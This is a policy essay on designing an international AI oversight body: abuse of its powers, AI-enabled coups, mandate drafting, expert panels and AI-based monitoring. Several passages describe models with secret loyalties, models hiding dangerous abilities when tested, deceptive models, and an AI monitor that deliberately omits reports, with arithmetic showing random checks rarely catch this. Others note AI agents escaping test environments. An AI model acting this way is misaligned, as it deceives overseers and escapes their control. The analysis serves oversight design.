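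The reasons for worrying less about the misuse of asteroid deflection are not as reassuring for an oversight body, because a legal power is as easy to use against the wrong target as the right one. An order to shut down a data centre works the same way whether the owner is training a dangerous model or has merely displeased the council. The closest equivalent to pushing the asteroid away again would be a quick appeal to someone outside the body who can cancel the order. Sagan and Ostro's solution, which was to survey the sky first and delay building the means of deflection, also transfers badly. A body could find out where the chips are before it received any power to shut them down, but dangerous AI capabilities may appear without decades of warning, so states that put off creating the power to intervene might not have it in time.

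### Seizing power with fewer people

Every ruler so far has needed other people, such as soldiers to fire and clerks to process orders, and a ruler falls if enough of them refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what happens if AI can do this work. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. A small group, or even one person, might be able to use such systems to seize power, including in an established democracy. According to the paper, the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

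Exclusive access would be one source of danger. Senior officials in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and build up power until they were ready to act. Another is secret loyalty, where a system serves one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone's. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that company executives may be tempted to instil such loyalties when AI capabilities jump suddenly. It adds that junior engineers are also a risk, because they handle the training data and the model directly and attract less attention than executives.

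These arguments are forecasts, since nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. If they are right, they weaken one reason to think that tyranny will end. The regimes Caplan describes softened when successors lost the will to continue, but a dictator with loyal machines would depend less on the will of officials. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could even leave an AI system in charge of the military and the surveillance network, with instructions to pursue the same goals after his death.

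An oversight body could help here or make matters worse. Davidson and colleagues want independent audits for secret loyalties, a task well suited to inspectors. They also want developers to share their best systems among several parties, and governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. A body that concentrated the chips, or the only permitted advanced models, in a few places would work against this advice. The MIRI draft would at first ban training a superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored AI project as one condition for ending the halt. Whoever ran that project could have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

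### Does oversight raise or lower the risk of tyranny?

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more. They write that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology, with little public supervision and few ways to stop them from keeping that control permanently. A halt would prevent this and leave time to set up better institutions. To limit abuse of the treaty, they suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

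Their comparison assumes that one company or government could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, and that states would use the extra time well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in a 2006 article that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in 2008 that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its owner could realign world politics. Much of the dispute depends on whether such a lead is possible. If competitors always catch up within months, unregulated AI is less likely to produce a single ruler, and the added danger from the body weighs more heavily. But refusing to build the body does not keep power dispersed if an early lead can grow because AI systems speed up further AI research.

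Another reply is that an inspectorate is far from a world government. The writer Robert Wright asked readers whether they would rather lose sovereignty over their freezer, which an international inspector might search for anthrax, or over their life. Caplan quotes him and calls this "best-case thinking". But Somin offers evidence for Wright's view. He notes that the World Trade Organization has reduced protectionism without becoming the start of a world government, and that the 1987 Montreal Protocol did much to protect the ozone layer. The IAEA has also sent out inspectors for more than sixty years without governing anyone.

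This reply assumes that the body's powers stay limited. The IAEA and the World Trade Organization have never had the power to decide who may develop a general-purpose technology, so their good record is weak evidence about a body that does. Caplan's opposing argument assumes that a body with strong powers will keep acquiring more, and his main example is the European Union, whose members wanted closer integration. Neither side has a case that closely resembles AI. Somin's preferred alternative, cooperation among a few major powers, is similar to the coalition led by the United States and China in the MIRI draft, but he would object to how much that coalition could control.

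### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows which assumptions matter most. All the numbers in it are invented, and they cover a period of fifty years. Let *u* be the chance that someone uses unregulated AI to seize power permanently, and *r* the share of that risk that an oversight body would remove. Let *b* be the new risk that someone becomes entrenched through the body. Then:

authoritarian risk with the body = *u* × (1 − *r*) + *b*

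The body therefore lowers the risk of tyranny when *b* is smaller than *r* × *u*. To include other AI catastrophes, such as extinction, let *c* be their chance without the body. Suppose the body cuts that chance by the same share *r*, and that tyranny and these other catastrophes never occur together and are equally bad. The body then lowers the total risk when *b* is smaller than *r* × (*c* + *u*).

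| Assumptions | Authoritarian risk without the body | Authoritarian risk with the body | Chance of other catastrophes at which the body lowers total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 4%, *r* = one half, *b* = 1% | 4% | 3% | Any |
| The same, but unregulated AI concentrates power less (*u* = 1%) | 1% | 1.5% | Above 1% |
| The same as the top row, but the body achieves little (*r* = one tenth) | 4% | 4.6% | Above 6% |
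| The same as the top row, but the body is easier to take over (*b* = 5%) | 4% | 7% | Above 6% |

If we consider only the risk of tyranny, changing any one of the three numbers can reverse the answer. The decisive number between Scher and Caplan is *u*, the chance that unregulated AI permanently puts a few people in charge. Two people who agree completely about the body can still reach opposite conclusions if only one of them accepts MIRI's view of that danger.

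Whether the body lowers total risk usually depends on the chance of other catastrophes. Scher and colleagues take 10% as a common expert estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. At 10%, the body lowers total risk in every row of the table, but at 0.5% it does so only in the top row. Caplan accepts this logic, writing that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action. He objects to people who are too quick to believe that it is doomed.

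The result also depends on how bad entrenchment is. If it counts as twice as bad as extinction, the body in the bottom row does more harm than good even when the chance of other catastrophes is 10%. The weighted total is then 19 with the body and 18 without it.

*Singleton* points out that showing a transparent world government is safer than a secretive one does not show that either is worth having. A safeguard changes the decision only if it moves the risk from one side of the break-even point to the other. If the chance of other catastrophes is 3%, the body in the bottom row is not worth creating. Safeguards that cut *b* from 5% to 1% would make it worth creating, provided they did not also make it much less effective.

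Keeping *b* to 1% over fifty years is demanding because it allows a risk of only about 0.02% a year. At Somin's example rate of 1% a year, the risk over fifty years would be 39%, and the body could not be justified in any row of the table, even if the chance of other catastrophes were 10%.

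## Setting the mandate and the amount of authority

Founders can make an oversight body less dangerous by narrowing its mandate, but it may then have no authority over the next dangerous technology. They must first choose which technologies it may oversee. The treaty can name one technology, as the IAEA's statute names atomic energy and the MIRI draft names AI. It can list several and let members add more. Or it can cover any technology that could cause a catastrophe, including those nobody has invented yet.

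Public health has tried both a list and a general definition. By the 1980s the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002. Because it was not on the list, the regulations did not oblige China to report it, and China did not report it until February 2003. In 2005 WHO's members replaced the list with a duty to report any event that might become an international health emergency, whatever its cause.

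They did not give WHO much more power to act on the reports. Its director-general can take advice from an emergency committee and declare an emergency, but can then only recommend measures, which states may ignore. WHO therefore has a very wide mandate and little authority within it. An AI body could instead have the power to halt a training run but no say over any other technology.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the WHO committee as a model for emergency cooperation on AI. Its proposed measures include suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of models and freezing financial flows. The committee is a reasonable precedent for bringing experts together quickly but a poor one for freezing money, because WHO has never had the power to order anything like that.

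### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for broad authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we have avoided drawing one so far by luck, and we can't uninvent a technology once we have drawn it.

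Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. Governments could not have removed those materials from the world, and sooner or later some people would have used them to destroy cities.

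His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

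- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

Whether a stronger global body would help depends on how a technology causes the harm. Bostrom distinguishes four ways:

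| How the technology causes devastation | Example | Would stronger global governance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes, if some states refuse to police their own people |
| Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Yes, it is the main remedy |
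| Very many people gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Yes, if some states leave the effort to others |
| The technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Not much, because well-coordinated actors would also go ahead |

He places a race to build superintelligence in the second row because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and being overtaken by someone more reckless.

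To protect itself against most of these dangers, the world would need both strong global governance and extremely effective policing inside every state. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a tag that everyone wears around the neck, which sends video and sound to AI systems that look for suspicious activity. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He writes that if one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, no state could be allowed to refuse such controls, even if its constitution protected privacy. A body that could impose them would have far more power than the inspectorates described so far.

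Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supports a narrow mandate to solve coordination problems when failure would devastate civilisation. He says that this need not include making states cooperate on other issues. A treaty based on his argument could therefore apply to any technology, but only when the potential harm is that severe.

He also argues against waiting until a black ball appears. Governments knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. With a new technology, the time between the first clear warning and when protection must be in place could be very short, or even negative. This could happen if people deny the danger or if explaining it would spread the dangerous knowledge.

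Bostrom agrees with Caplan that a captured world government could end political progress for good. He also concedes that any world government would be further from its citizens, and so more likely to drift away from their interests. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

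### Objections to the hypothesis

The Effective Altruism Forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom answers that a technology could be so easy to use that one person in a million would be enough. The objection is stronger for technologies that need a large team, because a would-be destroyer has to find many collaborators. The post also doubts that we must assume technology will keep developing. But the hypothesis only describes what happens if it does, and Bostrom considers a complete halt unrealistic and disastrous in itself.

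The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks the urn is too crude a model, because technologies develop in testable steps from earlier ones. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes that researchers map these connections, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's policies, not a criticism of them. A good map would strengthen the case for an extendable list, since the members could add a technology before it existed. But the capabilities of AI models are very hard to predict, so the map might be missing the branches a council most needed to know about.

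Ćirković also warns that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who suffers so much in China's Cultural Revolution that she invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual, and that governments should work against totalitarianism for this reason too.

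This may help less than it seems to. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of three orders of magnitude (on a logarithmic scale), halving the number of such people changes the outcome in about 10% of cases, because log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.10. With six orders of magnitude, the figure is 5%. By the same arithmetic, surveillance that doubled their number would add only a similar amount of risk, and it might more than offset that by stopping attacks.

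A government can also have the power to prevent a catastrophe but lack the will to use it. Many states subsidise fossil fuels, although they have the authority to stop. The hypothesis shows that some dangers may be impossible to control without a strong global body, but not that such a body would control them.

### Broad authority and its checks

A global body can have broad authority without being a world state. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that a global system able to settle disputes would reduce most risks of human extinction, because it would make wars and arms races between great powers less likely and help countries share the cost of common protection. Their definition covers everything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a single state that controls all armed force, and they think these versions would affect extinction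 risk quite similarly. If they are right, founders lose little safety by choosing a less centralised version, which would be easier to correct.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes one such version, an institution that restrains the most destructive weapons by requiring several separate authorities to agree on their use, without bringing those weapons under one central power. Applied to AI, this could mean that neither the host government nor the global body could approve a dangerous training run alone. The requirement would not help with an emergency halt, because waiting for a second signature could delay it.

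The historian Michael Bess sets out a fuller structure in his book *Planet in Peril*. In the chapter *Global Government in a World of Democracies and Dictatorships* (2022), he imagines a federal world government in 2150. A UN Office for Emerging Technologies would work alongside a stronger WHO and an office for climate change. To keep this system accountable, Bess wants a world constitution and a world court to settle disputes. Weighted voting would replace the veto in the Security Council, so that one country could no longer block a key policy.

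Bess expects all this to take a century of small reforms, driven by worsening crises. That is a reasonable schedule for a world constitution, but an office with a mandate for all emerging technologies could be set up much sooner. If the founders of an AI body copied only the office, it would hold broad powers for decades before the constitution and the court existed. Their treaty would need substitutes for both, such as explicit limits on the mandate and access to an outside court.

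### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a much narrower body. Their International AI Organization would check whether countries regulate their AI companies to an agreed minimum standard, and certify those that do. National regulators would oversee the companies, so foreign inspectors would have less opportunity to learn industrial secrets. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

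Participating countries would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Sanctions often fail because each government leaves the cost to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own certificate. Governments that wanted to let the violator off would have to coordinate to do so.

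The certification design does not cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. This is a large gap, because a government could put a dangerous project beyond the organisation's reach by transferring it to the army. Trade restrictions are also weakest against the countries that matter most. The United States has a huge home market and designs most of the leading chips, so it could bear the loss of a certificate far better than Kenya.

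A national regulator can respond quickly to a violation because it doesn't have to wait for an international vote. But the organisation learns about companies mainly through the regulators it certifies, and it may not discover a negligent regulator until after an accident. It can also only certify against standards that governments have agreed on. Trager and colleagues wanted a summit to start the process, and thought countries could agree on the structure, though not the standards, within six months of the summit. Several AI summits have taken place since 2023, but none has created the organisation.

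### Several overlapping institutions

Another way to avoid a single powerful body is to divide the work among several institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will be governed by a "regime complex", a group of overlapping institutions with no authority over one another. Climate policy already works this way, with a UN convention, the IPCC, several funds, the development banks and smaller groups of countries.

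The paper gives three reasons for preferring this arrangement. AI governance involves very different tasks, from assessing the science to restraining military uses, and specialised institutions can work on them at the same time. Each institution can choose suitable members, so a small group can act where a worldwide one would be deadlocked. And countries can begin with non-binding agreements while they negotiate treaties, and rely on those agreements if the negotiations fail.

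Nobody could take over such a system by capturing one institution, but the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that it can leave gaps, duplicate work and make governments harder to hold to account. A government that dislikes one forum can also turn to another or found a rival, which is most likely between adversaries such as the United States and China. A new technology could easily go without oversight, because no institution would be responsible for deciding who should handle it.

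In March 2024 the paper reported that the search for a single institution had faded. The call by Finland and Norway revived it two and a half years later. An AI body with real powers could still be one member of a regime complex, if its treaty defined where its work ended and the other members' work began.

| Design | Coverage | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| One named technology | Misses other dangers, including new ones closely related to the named one | Fast within its field, but a new field needs a new treaty |
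| An extendable list | Misses each new technology until the members add it | Depends on how quickly members recognise a danger and agree on it |
| Any catastrophic technology | Almost complete on paper | Can act at once, unless members dispute whether the danger is great enough |
| Certification of countries | Leaves out military AI and sees companies indirectly | Fast in countries with good regulators, slow wherever standards are missing |
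| Overlapping institutions | Wide, with gaps between institutions | Quick to start, slow in an emergency that needs one decision |

### How mandates grow without amendment

A mandate can expand without a change to its treaty. Under the doctrine of implied powers, an international organisation has the powers its treaty lists and any others it needs to carry out its duties. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied this doctrine in 1949, after assassins killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN Charter does not say that the UN may claim compensation from a state for harm to its staff, but the court decided that it could, because staff could not do their work without that protection.

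The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping forces, but when France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for them, the International Court of Justice held in 1962 that the costs were a proper UN expense because the forces served the UN's purposes. Members can also widen a mandate by a vote. In 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons decided by 82 votes to 24 that its staff should identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its fact-finding mission had previously established only whether attackers had used chemical weapons. Russia, Syria's ally, objected that the organisation had no right to do this.

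These extensions were useful, and a body that could never make one would soon fall behind the technology it oversees. But a doctrine that gives an organisation whatever powers it needs for its purpose gives very broad powers to one whose purpose is vague. If a treaty made it an AI body's purpose to "prevent catastrophe", the body's lawyers could argue that it needed to read private messages, since people might use them to plan one.

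In 1996 the International Court of Justice set a limit on the implied powers of UN agencies. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The judges refused to answer, by eleven votes to three, because a UN agency may ask the Court only legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. They reasoned that WHO may deal with the health effects of a nuclear explosion, but that those effects are the same whether or not the explosion is legal. States give each agency a specific field, and WHO could not use implied powers to enter one that belonged to the UN itself. On the same day, the Court did answer a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which has a general mandate.

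By the same reasoning, an AI body could study how AI models help people design viruses, but it probably could not limit the sale of machines that make DNA. This would help keep its mandate from growing, but would make it harder for the body to adapt. The protection is also incomplete, because no court automatically has the authority to stop an organisation that acts outside its mandate. The judges could rule on WHO's powers only because WHO had asked them a question.

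The UN Security Council shows how broadly a body can use a general mandate. The Charter makes it responsible for international peace and security, lets it decide what threatens them, and obliges all UN members to carry out its decisions. For decades it used this authority mainly in particular conflicts. Seventeen days after the September 2001 attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted resolution 1373, which required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' money and deny them refuge. Resolution 1540, in 2004, required every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups.

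Fifteen governments had in effect legislated for the whole world, without a time limit and without asking other states to ratify anything. No treaty could have matched that speed and coverage. But resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, which made it easier for governments to use the label against their opponents. Resolution 1540 was drafted more carefully, defining the groups it targeted and stating that it did not alter the responsibilities of the IAEA or the OPCW.

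The Security Council could impose duties about AI in the same way, whatever the AI body's own treaty said, unless one of its five permanent members vetoed them. An American veto seems likely for now, because President Trump has rejected international AI governance. The resolutions are more useful to a designer as a warning about how to word a mandate. A body that may act against any "catastrophic technology", and also decides what counts as one, would have much the same freedom in its field as the Security Council has over threats to peace.

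The 1957 treaty founding the European Economic Community included a compromise. Article 235 allowed the member governments to take powers that the treaty had left out, if the Community needed them to reach a stated objective and every government agreed. The members used it in 1979 to protect wild birds, eight years before the treaty gave the Community express powers over the environment. Such a clause makes any expansion of the mandate explicit and lets each government veto it. With forty members, unanimous agreement would often take too long for AI, so founders might prefer a qualified majority, although that could bind some states to a wider mandate against their will.

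### A drafting test

A designer can test a draft mandate by applying it to technologies its drafters did not have in mind. The table applies this test to three invented clauses. Clause A lets the body limit "the training of AI models above 10²⁴ FLOP". Clause B covers "AI systems, and any technology the members add to the annex". Clause C covers "any technology that could kill a tenth of humanity".

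| New development | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model that needs only 10²¹ FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the danger is great enough |
| An AI chip that does not use floating-point operations | Disputed | Covered | Covered if the danger is great enough |
| A cheap machine that makes viruses from downloaded genetic code | Not covered | Covered once the members add it | Probably covered |
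| A chatbot that campaigns for an opposition party | Covered if its training exceeded the limit | Covered | Not covered, unless the council claims that it could start a war |

Clause B looks moderate, but it gives the body authority over the chatbot, which no founder would have wanted. Adding a harm threshold would exclude most such cases. Clause C already excludes them, but applying it requires someone to estimate how many people an untested technology could kill.

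The next thing to check is who makes that estimate. If the council makes it, a majority can widen the mandate by declaring a technology dangerous. Giving the job to an independent scientific panel prevents the council from inventing a danger, but the council may have to wait while the panel argues. The draft could let the council act on its own estimate for thirty days and require the panel's agreement after that. It should also name a court that an affected state can ask for a ruling, since the judges in the WHO case could act only because a question had reached them.

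Finally, the draft should state what the body may not do, because lawyers can argue that powers it doesn't mention are implied. Reasonable prohibitions for an AI body would include commanding armed forces, training frontier models, restricting political speech, and using inspection records for anything except checking compliance. The designer should then check the prohibitions for exceptions. The UN Charter, for example, forbids the UN to intervene in essentially domestic matters but exempts the Security Council's enforcement measures. If the prohibitions are suspended in an emergency and the council can declare one, it can suspend them whenever it has the votes.

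## Giving the body its own knowledge of new risks

The usual way to stop a council from declaring emergencies to suit itself is to have scientists outside the council report whether a danger has changed. The council then decides only what to do about it.

An office that both judges a danger and chooses the response may exaggerate the danger to gain power. In the example of the forty states, the bloc that lowered the compute threshold could have told its own officials to report that small models were dangerous. The office may also play down a danger to avoid an unpopular decision. WHO's director-general does both jobs in a disease outbreak. WHO did not declare the West African Ebola outbreak an emergency until August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had reported it, when over 900 people had died. Internal emails later showed that senior officials had worried about angering the affected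 countries and hurting their economies. Those concerns are reasonable when choosing a response, but they have no bearing on how dangerous a virus is.

Under the MIRI draft treaty, the body's own staff propose new thresholds, and its director-general can temporarily impose urgent ones. This lets the body act quickly, but nobody outside it has to agree that the danger is real.

Scientists can answer only part of the question, though. They can show, for example, that a model trained with 10²² FLOP now passes a test of virus design that only 10²⁴ FLOP models passed a year earlier. How much risk forty countries should accept in return for faster medical research is a political choice, and a scientific panel that made it would soon hold both the power to assess risks and the power to decide which ones to accept.

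### Three ways to organise the experts

| | Who appoints the experts | Who can edit the text | How often they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol's assessment panels | States parties choose the co-chairs, who recruit most of the others | The experts, after peer review | At least every four years, and every year on technology |
| OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board | The director-general, from candidates whom states nominate | The board | After each session, usually once or twice a year, with a longer review every five years |
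| IPCC | Governments elect a bureau, which selects authors mostly from government nominations | Authors write the chapters, but governments approve the summary line by line | Every six to seven years, with special reports in between |

The Montreal Protocol's panels advise the states phasing out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, and those states use the findings when they tighten the limits. Governments can't rewrite the assessments, and the panels can draw on evidence that no government controls. In 2018, researchers who analysed air samples found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although states were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities moved against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

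The OPCW's board is independent of governments and also writes its own text, but it has had less information because it could not look inside government laboratories. In its report for the organisation's 2013 review conference, the board said it knew too little to comment on whether Novichoks, a family of Soviet nerve agents, existed. A former Soviet chemist had already published what he said were their structures. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and the following year the OPCW's members added these agents to the list of controlled chemicals.

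Line-by-line approval gives the IPCC's summaries unusual authority, because governments that have agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss them later. It also lets governments remove what embarrasses them. In 2014 they cut charts of emissions by country income group from one summary, although the charts remained in the longer report. Approval has become harder as climate policy has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), by the former UN negotiator Tony Oweke.

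For AI, even the four-year cycle is too slow. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 81-fold in four years, which would use up most of the MIRI draft's margin of 100 between two assessments. At sixfold a year, it falls about 1,300-fold. An AI body would need reports at least once a year and warnings at any time. These reports would get less checking than the IPCC's, whose long cycles give reviewers time to go through several drafts.

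The Montreal Protocol's editing rule suits a warning best, because under the IPCC's rule the country hosting a dangerous project could object to the sentence describing it. States could still approve a yearly summary line by line if they wanted the political commitment that comes with it. The OPCW's appointment method is the riskiest for a powerful body to copy, since a director-general could fill the board with people who share their views. Founders could instead let the director-general, the full assembly and national science academies each choose a third of the members.

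### The UN's panel on AI

The UN has a panel of this kind, but with a much weaker mandate. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly resolution that created it, provides for 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be UN employees. They must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can add briefs on single topics. Their remit excludes military AI.

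The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. António Guterres had proposed them after a review of more than 2,600 candidates. The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, though two American professors sit on it. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

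The first report came out on 1 July 2026, about four months after the panel's first meeting. The United Nations (2026) calls it preliminary and promises a comprehensive one in 2027. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act by the time they have it (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). AI models now score almost perfectly on many of the tests researchers use to compare them. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested, and could then hide a dangerous ability.

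The panel has no right of access to unreleased models. Its mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and the resolution gives it no power to test a model or demand a company's records. A member who works for an AI company may see unreleased models at work, but the panel can't rely on that or check it. This leaves it in much the same position as the OPCW's board in 2013. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres called for independent oversight mechanisms at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026. But only the General Assembly could widen the panel's mandate, and it may instead decide to change or end the panel's terms of reference in its 2027–28 session, soon after the first full report.

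It is unsettled how far governments can influence the text. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, and richer countries refused. The resolution they agreed on does not specify how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure. The panel says it had full discretion over its first report. But the UN's digital technologies office now coordinates the panel's secretariat, although governments had not wanted to entrust it to that office. The editing staff take instructions on content from the panel, which limits the office's influence as long as everyone respects the arrangement.

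### Dependence on the companies

Air sampling cannot reveal what an unreleased AI model can do. The UN panel found that governments mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share, and that developers largely design the tests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel then relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The panel had little choice, because its mandate covers only existing research, but it could have labelled each result with who produced and funded it.

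An oversight body with real powers would need the right to run its own tests, and its treaty would have to specify how much access inspectors get. If they can only type questions into a model, they see only its answers. One method of checking whether a model is being honest uses a second program to read the model's internal activity, and outsiders can't use it on a closed model unless the developer grants deeper access. The body should also keep its test questions secret, because a model trained on the answers will pass even if it lacks the ability the test measures.

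The body would also depend on companies for staff. Four of the UN panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence. Banning such members would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also exclude some of the people who know most, since companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel has long used engineers from industry. Many worked for companies that bought ozone-depleting chemicals and could switch once a substitute worked, so their interests differed from the producers'. An AI panel could similarly look for experts at companies that use AI, such as security engineers at banks, and exclude developers' employees from any finding about their own employer's models.

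Disclosure rules vary widely. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its authors' declarations confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish every member's interests and to bar members from working on topics where they have a conflict. WHO's experience supports their proposal. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, it kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to benefit drug companies. An outside review later found no evidence of commercial influence, but the secrecy had already made the accusation easy to believe.

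Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for presenting a broad consensus when its mandate is to record disagreements as well. Recording disagreements matters more for an oversight body, because often only a few experts will recognise a new danger at first.

### Using AI systems as monitors

A few dozen experts can't read every research paper, incident report and test log that might reveal a new danger, so an oversight body will want AI systems to do much of the first reading. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) proposes controlling such systems with ideas from administrative law, the law that governs public agencies. The US Congress has long had a similar problem, because it gives power to agencies whose staff know more than it does and may come to pursue different aims.

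American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. An AI monitor would likewise need a specific instruction, such as "report any model that helps an untrained person make a dangerous virus", not a general request to look for risks. Caputo suggests that people might have to make the most serious decisions themselves, including where to set critical risk thresholds, or at least supervise them closely. For the lower thresholds that determine when a model needs a full evaluation, an AI system could do the research and propose a number, and an accountable person would accept or reject it.

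Courts often can't judge whether an agency got the science right, but they can check whether it considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons. Caputo would hold AI systems to the same requirements and make them respond to public comments. The requirement to give real reasons is the hardest to apply to AI. A judge can compare an official's explanation with the agency's files and question witnesses. An AI model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, and the UN panel cites growing evidence of models that deceive people. Caputo hopes that better tools for examining models will eventually reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about a human official's. He calls his analysis preliminary, and nobody has yet tried these rules on an international body.

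If the body rents its AI monitor from a company it oversees, that company may know how to avoid detection, or could train the monitor to overlook the company's own models. The body could have systems from two rival developers read the same material, and refer every disagreement between them to a person.

People also need to check the reports the monitor dismisses. Suppose it reads 10,000 incident reports in a year, passes 200 to human analysts and dismisses 9,800, of which 20 are serious. If the analysts read a random 5% of the dismissed reports, or 490, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). At 10% the chance is 88%. But if the monitor deliberately hides a single report, a 5% sample has only a 5% chance of finding it, so random checks are much better at detecting frequent careless mistakes than a rare, deliberate omission.

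### Triggers that oblige the council to respond

A council can ignore an independent panel's warnings by leaving them off its agenda. An evidence trigger prevents this by setting a deadline for the council to consider specified kinds of evidence when they appear. The council can still decide that nothing should change. The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU created after the 2008 financial crisis, works in a similar way. It can't change financial rules, but authorities that receive its recommendations must act on them or explain why they haven't.

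An AI treaty could include these two triggers:

- If the panel finds that a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute threshold has passed the body's test for dangerous capabilities, the council must meet within 14 days. Within 30 days it must vote on whether to change the threshold and publish its reasons.
- If the body receives three reports within 90 days of AI agents escaping from test environments, the panel must assess the cause within three weeks. The council must then vote on whether to change the containment rules, and answer the panel's findings in writing.

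The first trigger works only if the panel can test models before their release. It also needs a test that stays difficult, so the panel should be able to replace the test without the council's permission. The second trigger relies on companies to report their own failures, and they will report fewer if they are punished for it. The review should therefore cover containment at every developer, not just those that reported failures. The hacking incidents of 2026 would probably have set off this trigger, since four companies reported them within months.

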